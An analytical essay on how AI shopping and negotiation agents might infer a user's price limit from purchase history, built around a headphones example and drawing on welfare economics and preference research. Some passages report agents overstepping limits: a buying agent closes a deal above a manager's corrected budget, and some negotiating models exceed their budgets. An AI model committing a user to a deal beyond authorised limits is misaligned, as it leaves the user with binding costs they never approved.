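# Revealed and Endorsed Preferences in AI Agents That Buy and Negotiate for a User

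## The problem of the inferred limit

An AI shopping agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that looks for products, bargains with sellers and in some cases pays on behalf of a user, known as its principal. The agent needs limits to bargain within, especially the highest price it may accept, and users seldom spell these out in full. In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (2017), Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues observed that negotiating software would have to strike deals with limited information about its user, since people are often unwilling or unable to sit through long questioning. An agent can fill the gap by inferring a limit from what the user has bought and refused before, but the user has not approved this inferred limit. Whether the agent may commit the user to a deal based on it depends partly on the evidence for the limit and partly on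 whether the agent has permission to act on it.

### A pair of headphones

A shopper asks her agent to buy headphones but doesn't set a maximum price. The agent bargains with a seller, whose final offer is $165. The agent has a record of six earlier decisions she made about similar headphones.

| Occasion | Price | What the shopper did |
|---|---|---|
| Calm day | $90 | Bought |
| Calm day | $120 | Bought |
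| Calm day | $140 | Declined |
| Late-night flash sale | $150 | Bought |
| Late-night flash sale | $180 | Bought, then sent the pair back |
| Late-night flash sale | $200 | Declined |

If the agent's rule is "the highest price she ever paid", its limit is $180 and it accepts the offer. If the rule is "the highest price she paid on a calm day", the limit is $120 and it refuses. Small changes to a rule can reverse the decision. If the first rule leaves out the pair she returned, the limit drops to $150 and the agent refuses. An agent that looks only at flash sales and stays below the lowest price she declined there may pay up to just under $200.

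These rules are all easy to program, and each is defensible. They differ in which of the shopper's decisions they count, and she has not said which ones should count.

### What purchases and refusals establish

A buyer's reservation price is the highest price she would pay rather than walk away. A purchase sets only a lower bound on it. When the shopper paid $120, she was willing to pay at least that much at that moment, but she might also have paid $135 if the seller had asked for it. The estimate has no upper bound until she refuses a price.

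Economists worked out this logic for surveys that ask people whether they would pay a given sum for something, such as an environmental improvement. *One-and-One-Half Bound Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation* (Cooper, Hanemann and Signorello, 2001) sets it out formally. Let C be the most a person would pay and B the price she is asked to pay. A "yes" means that C is at least B, and a "no" means that C is below B. A "yes" at one price followed by a "no" at a higher one puts C between the two.

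This gives 120 ≤ C < 140 for the shopper's calm days and 180 ≤ C < 200 for the flash sales. The brackets do not overlap, so no single fixed limit fits all six decisions. The seller's $165 is above the calm bracket and below the flash-sale bracket, so the choice of rule decides the outcome. If the agent disregards the returned pair, the flash-sale bracket widens to 150 ≤ C < 200. That range includes $165, so even the flash-sale record would not settle whether the offer is within the shopper's limit.

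Purchases without refusals are even weaker evidence. In the method that Cooper and colleagues describe, the researcher cannot see C and treats it as a draw from a probability distribution G, where G(B) is the chance that C lies below B. The chance of a "yes" at price B is then 1 − G(B), and the researcher looks for the distribution that makes the observed answers most likely. If the agent had only the shopper's four purchases, each would become more likely the higher the agent assumed her limit to be, so the best fit would be a limit above any price she has ever met. To get a usable figure, the agent must add an assumption, for instance that she resembles other customers or that she never pays more than the usual market price. An agent that relies on a shop's order history faces this problem in practice, because the history lists purchases but doesn't record when a shopper closes the page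 on a $140 pair.

Refusals need interpretation too. Cooper and colleagues review several explanations of why people's answers to a second price often conflict with their answers to the first. One is that the second question feels like bargaining, so people say "no" to drive the price down. The shopper may have refused $140 for this reason, or because she had seen the same pair for $120 in another shop. Either way, she might pay $140 on another day.

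The agent also has to judge whether decisions made at different times express the same underlying value. Cameron and Quiggin, in *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire*, found that the values behind a person's first and second answers are closely correlated but "definitely not identical", and that treating them as identical can badly distort the estimate. Those answers came from a single questionnaire, whereas the shopper's six decisions come from different days, and three were made late at night under the pressure of a sale.

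The shopper may not have an exact limit. Wang, Venkatesh and Chatterjee (2007), in *Reservation Price as a Range*, noticed that researchers used "reservation price" for different things: the highest price at which a buyer will certainly buy, the price at which she is as likely to buy as not, and the lowest price at which she will certainly refuse. These are the same only if she switches from "yes" to "no" at a single point. In two studies, students had the chance to buy Belgian chocolate or Australian wine with their own money, and a method that measured the whole range predicted their behaviour better than established methods did. The gap between $120 and $140 in the shopper's calm record could therefore mean that the agent doesn't know her exact limit, or that she is undecided between those prices. If she is undecided, more data won't remove the gap, and the agent will still have to choose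 which end of the range to treat as its limit.

### The cost of a wrong limit

Suppose the shopper's true limit is either $130 or $190, the midpoints of the two brackets. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, scores a buyer's deal as the reservation price minus the price paid, with zero for no deal. On that measure, accepting $165 costs the shopper $35 if her limit is $130 and gains her $25 if it is $190. If q is the probability that her limit is $190, the agent should accept when 25q is greater than 35(1 − q), or when q is above about 58%.

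The sum is simple because it counts a dollar overpaid and a dollar of missed benefit as equal, which the shopper may not do. She may mind overpaying more, because it leaves her with a bill or, at best, a parcel to send back, whereas after a missed deal she still has her money and can try other sellers. But the missed deal may be worse if the pair is the last in stock and she needs it for a flight tomorrow. The instructions in TERMS-Bench also give the agent the buyer's reservation price and forbid it to accept anything higher. The headphone agent has no such number, and a better estimate of q would not show how the shopper weighs the two mistakes.

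An agent that infers too high a limit can cost the user money even if the final price stays below the true limit. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real products, including cars and electronics, and varied the budget they gave the buyer's agent. Agents with generous budgets tended to settle early despite instructions to get the lowest possible price, while those with tighter budgets won larger discounts on the same goods. An agent that puts the shopper's limit at $180 might therefore settle at $125 with a seller who would have come down to $110. Some buyers' agents in the same experiments exceeded their budgets, which better inference would not fix because they already knew the limit. Others kept haggling without reaching a deal.

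### Revealed, stated and endorsed preferences

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) contrasts revealed preferences with normative preferences, which are the person's actual interests. It lists five circumstances in which the two are likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. A late-night flash sale is a form of marketing, which is a reason to look more closely at the $150 and $180 purchases, though it doesn't prove they were mistakes.

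A stated preference is one a person puts into words, for example by telling the agent to spend no more than $130. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares stating a preference with showing it through choices as ways of instructing an AI agent. In principle, users can describe a preference as precisely as they like, whereas a handful of choices typically isn't enough to determine it. In practice, though, people leave things out of what they write.

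An endorsed preference is one that a person accepts as a guide to action after considering it. It reflects her judgement and can differ from her interests, since people sometimes endorse bad plans on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses a related idea, reflective endorsement, which is how far a person still supports the course of events when she looks back on it later. The shopper's return of the $180 headphones may mean that she did not endorse the purchase, or that they hurt her ears.

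Even a stated limit may not be one the user endorses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a company whose buying agent negotiates for server hardware over several days. The manager mistakenly authorises $20,000 instead of $10,000, and corrects the figure partway through. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the corrected limit. Because the seller is another organisation, the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. The proposed remedy is for the agent to seek confirmation before it commits to the final deal.

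### Recommending and committing

If the agent only recommends the headphones at $165, the shopper can ignore a suggestion based on a wrong inference. If the agent accepts the seller's offer, it makes a binding commitment to the seller on her behalf, and she can't undo it just by disagreeing later. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The same itinerary would have done no harm as a search result.

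*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) separates how well a product fits a user from how far an agent may go towards buying it without asking, and argues that a good fit does not by itself justify a purchase. Many users seem to make a similar distinction. In a survey of 25,590 people that the paper cites, 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

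In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded in an office marketplace on behalf of 69 employees without asking them for further approval. Anthropic had first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, the employees exchanged the goods, and most were broadly satisfied. One employee received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. His agent had judged his taste very well but bought something he would probably not have bought himself. Anthropic added that it did not think agents should operate this way in the real world.

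A user can approve a commitment at two times. Confirmation is her express approval of a particular limit or transaction before the agent commits to it. Standing authorization is her advance approval of a class of future acts within stated bounds. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, illustrates standing authorization with a digital certificate stating that one party may buy up to €100 on behalf of another. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which covers agents that act inside a user's online accounts, argues that such authorization should be explicit, limited to a specific task and revocable, and that it should say which actions still need separate confirmation.

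### Accuracy and authority

An agent may infer a user's limit accurately without thereby gaining the authority to commit the user. A neighbour may know to the dollar what someone would pay for a car and still have no power to buy it in that person's name. An agent may also have authority to act on a limit that is wrong, as when a user types $500 but means $50. Three positions on the inferred limit follow from different views of how accuracy and authority are related.

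The first view is that **accuracy is enough**. If the agent can predict with sufficient confidence that the shopper would agree to $165, asking her adds little more than delay. This is most persuasive for small, repeated purchases, where the record is long and mistakes cost little. But its defenders have to say what the agent is predicting, since the shopper appears to give different answers at noon and at midnight. They also have to answer the objection that predicting someone's decision is not the same as letting her make it.

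According to the claim that **general permission is enough**, the agent's authority comes from what the user said. She says, in effect, "work out from my past purchases what I would pay, and buy." She has approved a method without seeing the figure it produces, and the dispute is over whether approving the method also approves the figure. The headphones example is difficult for this claim because her instruction fits an agent that stops at $120 as well as one that goes to $180. A standing authorization up to €100 avoids this problem because anyone can check whether a purchase falls within it.

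On the strictest view, **each inferred limit needs confirmation**. The agent may use an unconfirmed limit to search and bargain, but the shopper must confirm the figure before the agent accepts an offer that depends on it. The negotiation experiments in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) use a similar rule, under which a user who is present must consent to an offer the agent has accepted before the deal is final. The shopper could also confirm a ceiling once, say $170 for this pair, and leave the agent free to bargain beneath it. As Shimizu and colleagues point out, an agent that always asks hands every transaction back to the human it was supposed to relieve, and a seller's offer may lapse while the agent waits for an answer. The shopper may also say yes without endorsing the limit, for example if the agent asks at midnight when a sale is about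 to end.

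## What inconsistent choices can establish

The shopper's record contains two limits, one for calm days and one for late-night sales, and the seller's $165 falls between them. Economists faced the same problem when experiments showed that people choose differently depending on the wording of a question or the time of day. Standard welfare economics counts a person as better off with whatever she would choose, so it can't rank two options if she would choose one at noon and the other at midnight. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed ranking options only when a person's choices between them agree.

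### Choice situations and their conditions

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options open to the person, given the information she has. The second element, d, is an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect what she picks but should not count when someone evaluates the result. Examples are the time of the choice, how the options appear on the page, and an arbitrary number she has just heard. C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose in that situation.

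In the headphones example, X contains two options at any given price, buying the pair or keeping the money. The calm day and the late-night flash sale are two values of d.

The boundary between the option and the condition isn't obvious. If every detail of an occasion were part of the option, no option would come up twice, and past choices would give no guidance. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision, a test that suits a shopping agent well. A car's colour belongs to the option because it is the same whoever chooses the car, while the hour of the decision belongs to the condition because its significance depends on who is choosing. On this test, the late hour and the countdown on the sale page are ancillary, but a flight the next morning is not, because it changes what the headphones are worth to the shopper whoever buys them. Some features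 are harder to place. If she enjoys catching a bargain, the sale may be part of what she is paying for, and her two limits may apply to two different goods.

The test also counts against having the agent use the higher limit after 11 p.m. and the lower one at noon. Bernheim and Rangel consider this kind of rule for people whose choices change over time, but note that no existing work on such choices adopts it, because choosing at a given hour means something different when someone else makes the choice.

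### Unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel write xP\*y, and say that x is unambiguously chosen over y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. More exactly, xP\*y holds when y is outside C(X, d) for every situation (X, d) in G that offers both x and y. G is the welfare-relevant domain, the collection of situations from which the analyst takes guidance. A single choice of y in G when x is available removes the ranking. If the person has consistent preferences under each condition, and any set of options can arise under any condition, xP\*y holds exactly when she prefers x to y under every condition.

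A ranking that contains a cycle is useless as a guide. Suppose the shopper picks model A over model B, B over C, and C over A. An agent that acted on these choices could swap C for B, B for A, and A for C, paying a little each time and ending where it began. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P\* has no cycles under two assumptions. The first is that, for every finite set of options, the domain includes a situation in which the person faces exactly that set. The second is that she is willing to choose something in every situation in the domain.

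Suppose that A P\* B, B P\* C and C P\* A all hold. The shopper must sometimes face all three models at once and choose one. She cannot choose A, because C is available and C P\* A rules that out. She cannot choose B or C for the same reason, so the three rankings cannot all hold. The argument works for a cycle of any length.

The assumption about sets is essential. If the domain contains only choices between pairs, the cycle remains. If it also contains the three-way choice, and the shopper picks A from all three, C no longer ranks above A, because she has chosen A with C on offer. A still ranks above B, and B above C, but neither A nor C ranks above the other. P\* can therefore be free of cycles without being transitive. To use P\*, an agent has to know or predict what the shopper would choose from all three models, and an order history rarely shows what else was on the page.

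### The headphones under the criterion

Each of the shopper's six decisions involves only buying or declining, so cycles aren't the problem here. But six decisions are little evidence, and the agent also needs to assume that if she buys at some price, she would buy at any lower price in the same conditions. It follows that if she declines a price, she would decline any higher one. The table shows what the agent can infer from her decisions under this assumption.

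| Price | Calm day | Flash sale | Ranking under P\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 | Buys | Buys | Buying over declining |
| Between $120 and $140 | No data | Buys | Unknown |
| $140 to $180 | Declines | Buys | None, because the conditions conflict |
| Between $180 and $200 | Declines | No data | Unknown |
| $200 and above | Declines | Declines | Declining over buying |

At $165, neither accepting nor declining is better by the criterion. Both are what Bernheim and Rangel call weak individual welfare optima, meaning that she doesn't unambiguously choose any other available option over either one.

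More observations can fill gaps in the agent's data but cannot resolve conflicts in it. If the agent learns that she would pay $130 on a calm day, buying at $130 becomes unambiguous. If she would not, the range of conflicting prices extends down to $130. At $165, the agent already has conflicting answers from calm days and flash sales, and observing more of either would only repeat them. Observing her under a third condition would not help either, because adding situations to the domain can remove rankings from P\* but never create them. For the same reason, buying at $120 is unambiguous only across the two kinds of occasion in the table, and one refusal at $110 in a lean month would make it ambiguous.

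The shopper in effect has two reservation prices instead of one. She always buys below her calm-day limit and always declines above her flash-sale limit. Bernheim and Rangel treat compensation similarly. Standard theory has a single sum that makes up for a price rise, while theirs has a higher and a lower one, which converge as a person's choices become more consistent. An agent could ignore a $2 gap between the shopper's noon and midnight limits, but the gap is at least $40.

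Bernheim and Rangel show that no relation can rank more options than P\* without overruling a choice. Any rule that ranks buying against not buying at $165 must therefore treat one of the shopper's own choices as inferior, either her calm refusal or her late-night purchase. There may be a good reason to do so, but it has to come from outside the six decisions.

### Discarding choices as mistakes

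The choices support refusing if we exclude the late-night decisions, and accepting if we exclude those made on calm days. Bernheim and Rangel describe the same problem with a person who reverses a decision as the moment approaches. Some will trust her earlier choice because she made it away from temptation, while others will trust the later one because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is close. The pattern of choices gives no reason to prefer either view.

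The agent could ask the shopper, on a quiet afternoon, which of her purchases it should go by. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice between choices a meta-choice, and they object that it is just another choice made under particular conditions. She may favor the purchases she made when calm if asked in the afternoon, but not if asked at midnight. Preferring the afternoon answer already assumes that calm conditions are better, and asking her which answer to trust raises the same problem again. Her answer could still matter because she may have the authority to decide which rule the agent follows, however she came to her view. That authority wouldn't depend on the afternoon answer being a better measure of her welfare.

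Bernheim and Rangel accept excluding a choice mainly when the person failed to process information correctly. If she misunderstands her options, her choice is poor evidence about the options she really had. For example, when American visitors to Britain look only to the left before stepping into the road, their choice doesn't show that they want to be run over. On this account, a mistake is a choice made in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in sound ones. Classifying a situation as suspect requires evidence other than choices, such as a test of what the person knew, her own statement that she overlooked something, or findings from psychology and neuroscience.

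In the shopper's case, the evidence might be a sale page that showed a false "usual price" of $320, or a countdown that restarted when it reached zero. If she believed either, she misjudged her alternatives, and the agent has a reason to disregard what she bought there. Tiredness alone is weaker evidence, because she may still have known what she was buying and how much she was paying.

How much the agent discards also matters. If it drops only the pair she sent back, it has no data at $165 instead of conflicting data. If it then learned that she would decline $165 even in a sale, declining would be the clear choice.

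Bernheim and Rangel also consider keeping the coherent part of a person's behaviour and ignoring isolated anomalies, but they note that all behaviour is coherent if one looks at a small enough part of it. The shopper's calm decisions fit one limit and her late-night decisions fit another, so neither group is clearly the anomaly.

### When choices and interests come apart

Studies of saving and borrowing offer examples of evidence from outside a choice. Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs, including marketing and passive choice, and explain how each makes people's choices differ from what is in their interest.

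Passive choices can be poor evidence of what people want. At four companies, 25% to 43% of employees had joined the retirement plan six months after being hired if they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% if the company enrolled them unless they opted out. The employees had the same options either way, so membership reveals little about how much they wanted to save. For the same reason, an agent can't treat an automatically renewing subscription as proof of what its user is willing to pay. Complexity also makes choices less reliable evidence of preferences, because people either avoid products they find hard to understand or misjudge their value.

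Choices are also a weaker guide to preferences when people are inexperienced. New credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee lowers the chance of paying it again the next month by a third. The fees are evidently not a sign that most newcomers value being able to pay late. By the same reasoning, an agent should give more weight to the fifth pair of headphones someone buys than to the first. Marketing can distort choices too. Beshears and colleagues point to funds that track the same share index but charge fees that differ by a factor of ten, which differences in service do not explain.

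The last warning sign is timing, which they illustrate with a short calculation. A person gives full weight to what happens now and half weight to everything later. A task takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period afterwards. Beforehand, both lie in the future, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and she plans to do it. When the day comes, it is worth −4 + 3 = −1, and she puts it off. A purchase on credit that brings 4 units of pleasure now and a bill of 6 later is worth −1 beforehand and +1 when she buys. This describes someone who resolves not to buy and then buys. It fits the headphone record less well, because the shopper also made her calm decisions on the spot and, as far as anyone knows, had made no resolution.

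None of these signs proves that a particular choice was a mistake. Beshears and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several measures of a person's interests, including what she chooses when a form has no default, what she chooses after long experience, and what she says she wants. They would let a government or an employer offer advice that people are free to ignore when the measures agree, but they want the government to withdraw when the measures conflict.

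If the shopper's calm refusals, the returned pair and her own account all suggested a limit below $165, an agent would have good reason to advise against the offer. This argument doesn't cover an agent that makes binding decisions for her, because the advice is justified partly by her freedom to ignore it.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no algorithm can work out both what a person wants and what mistakes she makes from her behaviour alone, however much data it has. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour with whatever biases she has. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner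 that would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule out any account of what she wants.

Three explanations fit all six of the shopper's decisions about the headphones. Her true limit may be $130, with late-night sales pushing her $60 above it. It may instead be $190, with excessive thrift holding her $60 below it on calm days. Or she may have no bias and simply get $60 worth of enjoyment from buying in a sale. All three explanations make the same predictions about what she will do later under either condition, but they differ on whether the agent should accept a price of $165. It should refuse if sales push her too high and accept if thrift holds her too low. If she enjoys sales, the answer depends on whether she would get the same enjoyment from a deal the agent made for her.

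The usual advice to prefer the simplest explanation may not identify what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would produce a given planner and reward function. Any such pair contains everything needed to reproduce the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the shortest description of that behaviour. Several absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. In one, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does; in another, she is perfectly anti-rational and wants the reverse; in a third, she wants nothing and acts as she does regardless. A correct account of her wants and biases may well be longer, because it also has to distinguish the two.

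Simplicity can't decide between the two readings in the headphone example either, since a $130 limit with $60 added for sales is exactly as simple as a $190 limit with $60 taken off for thrift. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that observation cannot supply them. People rely on such assumptions whenever they guess what a friend really wants, and a designer can build them into an agent. The designer is then judging what counts as a mistake in the shopper's purchases, and the shopper may never have seen that judgement.

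*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) describes a related problem for anyone who delegates. A man divides a sum of money equally with a partner, purely to avoid guilt. He might be happier if someone else imposed a division that gave him everything, but his choices cannot reveal this, because even choosing to let someone else decide would leave him responsible for the outcome. Similarly, if a shopper has refused to buy $140 headphones because she considers them an extravagance, her refusals don't show whether she would be delighted or furious if her agent bought them without asking.

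### The dispute over purified preferences

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have preferred had she reasoned correctly. They call this practice "preference purification", a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends a version of it. They consider Bernheim and Rangel's removal of suspect choices similar.

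Their objection is that an inconsistency doesn't show which of the choices is wrong. In one experiment they discuss, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money put a median value of $3.12 on the mug, while students who were first given the mug and then considered selling it back put a median value of $7.12 on it. Holding a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are clearer, such as when energy suppliers sell an identical product at different tariffs. A customer who pays more than she needs to has then made a mistake on almost any view of what she wants.

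If another shop sells the same headphones on the same terms for $120, paying $165 is an error like the wrong tariff, and the agent can correct it without a theory of the shopper's true self. Her willingness to pay $165 at midnight but not at noon is more like the mug example.

Purification also assumes that perfect reasoning would produce a single answer. The economists whom Infante and colleagues criticise reason as if each person had a perfectly rational agent inside, hidden by faulty psychology. Infante and colleagues question this with an imaginary man called Joe, who is more likely to choose cream cake in a cafeteria when it is prominently displayed. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe but has enormous intelligence, memory, knowledge and self-control. The cake's position might still affect SuperReasoner, because seeing the cake can make it more appealing without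 causing any false belief. If so, there is no hidden, consistent preference to recover.

Hausman replied that we can identify what matters to Joe without supposing such an inner agent. Joe cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, which suggests that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. Hausman treats preferences as evidence about well-being, rather than equating well-being with getting what one prefers. He accepts that underlying preferences may be hard to elicit in practice.

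Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), answered that regret also depends on context. Joe regrets eating the cake when he sees his waistline in a mirror. But if he had reached the counter hungry and without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. He cares about both his health and small pleasures, and how he weighs them depends on what has his attention. Asking him which preference is his real one doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on the context.

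Hausman's argument is strongest when a concern appears in many different settings. If the shopper had set a monthly budget, kept to it for a year and returned the sale purchases that put her over it, an agent could reasonably treat those purchases as lapses. But her record contains only one return, and the reason for it is unknown.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without the odd psychology of an inner agent. The defense relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. In the headphones example, though, raising the noon limit would make the user's attitudes fit together just as well as lowering the midnight limit.

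### Making a rule, or leaving the choice open

Some decisions have to rest on inconsistent preferences. In *Debiasing or regularisation?*, Sugden (2022) discusses health services that must choose between treatments using surveys in which people's answers conflict. He argues that a planner may legitimately "regularise" the answers into a consistent ranking, as long as nobody presents the result as the respondents' true preferences. The planner selects a theory of how people actually choose, a standard of consistency, and a function that converts actual preferences into consistent ones. One desirable property of the function is that it leaves consistent preferences unchanged.

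For the shopper, the theory could be that her limit is $130 on calm days and $190 during sales, and the standard could be that a buyer should have one limit at all times. The function might then pick the lower figure, the average of $160, or the higher figure. All three options would leave a consistent shopper's limit unchanged, but the agent would refuse a price of $165 under the first two and accept it under the third. Choosing among them is a policy decision for the agent's designer. Telling the shopper that the result is "what you really wanted" would wrongly present that decision as a fact about her.

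Sugden argues that public officials owe citizens a consistent justification for what they do, but that private individuals are entitled to take one choice at a time and not care whether their choices match. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he proposes valuing opportunity instead of welfare based on preferences. In his view, a person is better off with a wider set of options because she can then act on whatever she turns out to want, whether or not her wants are coherent.

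On that view, the agent should try to keep the seller's offer open and show it to the shopper, because she could then still choose either the headphones or the money. Accepting would leave her with only the headphones, and refusing would leave her with only the money. A criterion that ranks one set of options above another only when it contains the other cannot rank these two outcomes.

Opportunity also has drawbacks, however. The seller may not wait, and a user can have too many options to consider. Bernheim and Rangel give the example, loosely based on an experiment, of someone who picks strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour but takes nothing when there are thirty. A shopper whose agent sends her thirty open offers may also take nothing, and she may have handed over the task to avoid such a list.

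### Judging a purchase by later dissatisfaction

*Constructive Alignment* judges a course of events by how the shopper sees it afterwards, whereas the approaches above start from what she has already done. Let τ be everything that happens up to a time T, including changes in her beliefs and preferences, and let θ_T be her preferences at T. D_refl(τ; θ_T) is her dissatisfaction with τ, judged by θ_T. It is high if she would then think some readily available change to τ would have been better, and low if she firmly endorses what happened. An AI system meets the standard of reflective endorsement if D_refl stays within a set tolerance, ε_refl.

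P\* treats midnight and noon equally, but under this definition the shopper's view at T decides, so the result depends on when T falls. The shopper may resent the bill the next morning and be glad of the headphones six months later. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the standard depends on the time horizon and mentions averaging over a period as an alternative. It leaves open how to measure dissatisfaction, and treats that as a choice that involves moral judgment.

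An agent that must answer the seller now cannot know what the shopper will prefer later. It can only predict how dissatisfied she would be if it accepted and if it refused, and it bases those predictions largely on the same purchase record from which it could not determine her limit. The agent's decision may also change her later preferences, because people often value something more after choosing it. A purchase can therefore help produce the approval that later seems to justify it. This is one reason the framework separately limits how far a system may shift a person's preferences.

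The available evidence is also lopsided. A shop's records show that she returned a pair, but not that she wished she had bought one. An agent that learned about dissatisfaction only from returns would become too reluctant to buy.

The definition still shows a designer what to ask users some time after a purchase, and a strong prediction of regret is a good reason for an agent to hold back. Another part of *Constructive Alignment* is more practical for the decision at hand. When estimates of someone's preferences are uncertain or in conflict, the paper favours actions that keep her future options open over a strong commitment to a goal that may be mistaken. At $165, that would usually mean asking the shopper, or asking the seller for more time.

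If neither is possible and the agent already has permission to buy, the answer depends on the terms of the deal. Buying the last pair in stock may leave her with more options than refusing it if she can return it for free within 30 days.

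## Purchases and clicks that people later disown

The shopper's agent could give less weight to her flash-sale purchases if it knew that she later disowned them. An order history rarely shows this, but several studies have followed people after they made a choice. Few measured regret, and most found a conflict between two choices, or between what people paid for and what they used. Such a conflict doesn't by itself show which side the person endorses.

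### Choosing ahead and choosing now

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose between fruit and unhealthy snacks, such as chocolate bars and crisps, for delivery a week later. When the researchers returned, they pretended to have no record of the first choice and let everyone choose again. Of the 99 people who had picked fruit in advance, about 70 switched to an unhealthy snack when they could have it at once. Only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit.

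The researchers also varied how hungry people were by visiting either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. They told people in advance what time of day the snack would arrive.

| Appetite when choosing ahead | Appetite at delivery | Chose an unhealthy snack ahead | Fruit choosers who later switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 39 of 50 | 82% |
| Satisfied | Hungry | 27 of 50 | 82% |
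| Hungry | Satisfied | 22 of 50 | 69% |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 13 of 50 | 62% |

People choosing snacks a week ahead picked more unhealthy ones if they were hungry at the time, even though that hunger would be gone by the following week. Choosing in advance therefore doesn't prevent a passing mood from affecting the decision. If an agent asks a shopper on Monday for a price ceiling to use on Friday, her answer may depend on how she feels on Monday.

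In the first and last rows, people were equally hungry on both occasions, so they could have predicted their later wishes from their present ones, but many still switched. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that they were willing to demand self-control of their future selves but not of their present selves. If so, the first choice was a resolution rather than a forecast. An agent should update a forecast when circumstances change, but a user who makes a resolution may want the agent to hold her to it.

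The experiment doesn't show which snack people endorsed, because nobody asked them afterwards. Many participants felt they ought to take the snack they had first chosen, until the researchers reminded them they could have any snack. The reminder may have led more people to switch.

The effect is much smaller in real grocery orders. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2010), in *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, analysed more than a million orders that customers of a North American online grocer placed in 2005 for delivery one to five days later. The researchers paid 154 people to rate types of food as things one wants to eat or should eat, then compared orders by the same customer. For each extra day between order and delivery, customers spent about 2% less. Between two and five days ahead, each extra day raised the share of fresh food by 0.24 percentage points, or 37 cents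 on an average order of about $155, and lowered the share of treats by 0.04 points, or 7 cents.

Orders for the next day did not fit the pattern and contained about as much healthy food as orders placed two days ahead. In a follow-up survey of 230 people, those who imagined ordering for tomorrow had more specific meals in mind, which may explain the exception. Milkman and colleagues also say they cannot tell what causes the main trend, because whatever leads people to plan ahead may also lead them to eat better or spend less.

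Participants in the Amsterdam study could eat the chocolate immediately, whereas every customer in the grocery study had to wait at least a day for their order. Headphones bought online are more like the groceries because they also take time to arrive, so an agent shouldn't assume that its user's online purchases are as unstable as choices of snacks to eat right away.

### Paying for a plan that fails

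An agent should not always trust decisions people make calmly and well in advance, as gym contracts show. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) matched the contracts of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs with card records of their visits over about three years. Members could pay by the month, by the year or by the visit, and at two of the clubs a pass for ten visits cost $100.

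The researchers examined 866 people who took a monthly contract without an employer subsidy. In their first six months, these members paid an average of $75 a month and visited 4.4 times a month, or about $17 a visit. Four in five would have spent less by paying per visit. The average member who joined before October 1997 spent $1,423 over the whole membership and could have saved $614 of that by using passes.

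At $75 a month, the contract is cheaper than passes only for someone who goes at least eight times a month. Many buyers may have expected to. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 gym-goers at a Californian shopping mall how often they would go in the following month. The average answer was 9.5, more than twice the clubs' actual average of 4.2. The people at the mall were not the members in the records, so the comparison is indirect. When asked to assume five visits a month, 30 of the 48 preferred passes to a $70 monthly contract. This comes closer than most studies to testing endorsement, because the respondents said what they would choose given a realistic forecast.

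The other 18 still preferred the contract, and some members may have had good reason to. Someone who knows her willpower is weak might pay a flat fee so that each visit feels free. She would be paying more per visit for the motivation, which would not be a mistake. But this doesn't explain the inflated forecasts. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the simplest explanation for their results as a whole, though they accept that pressure from sales staff could explain most of them.

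The contract would also mislead an observer who treated it as a revealed preference. DellaVigna and Malmendier point out that anyone who saw only the contracts and assumed that members forecast their visits correctly would conclude that monthly members went at least twice a week. An agent that made the same assumption might renew the membership and buy running shoes.

### Impulse buying and regret

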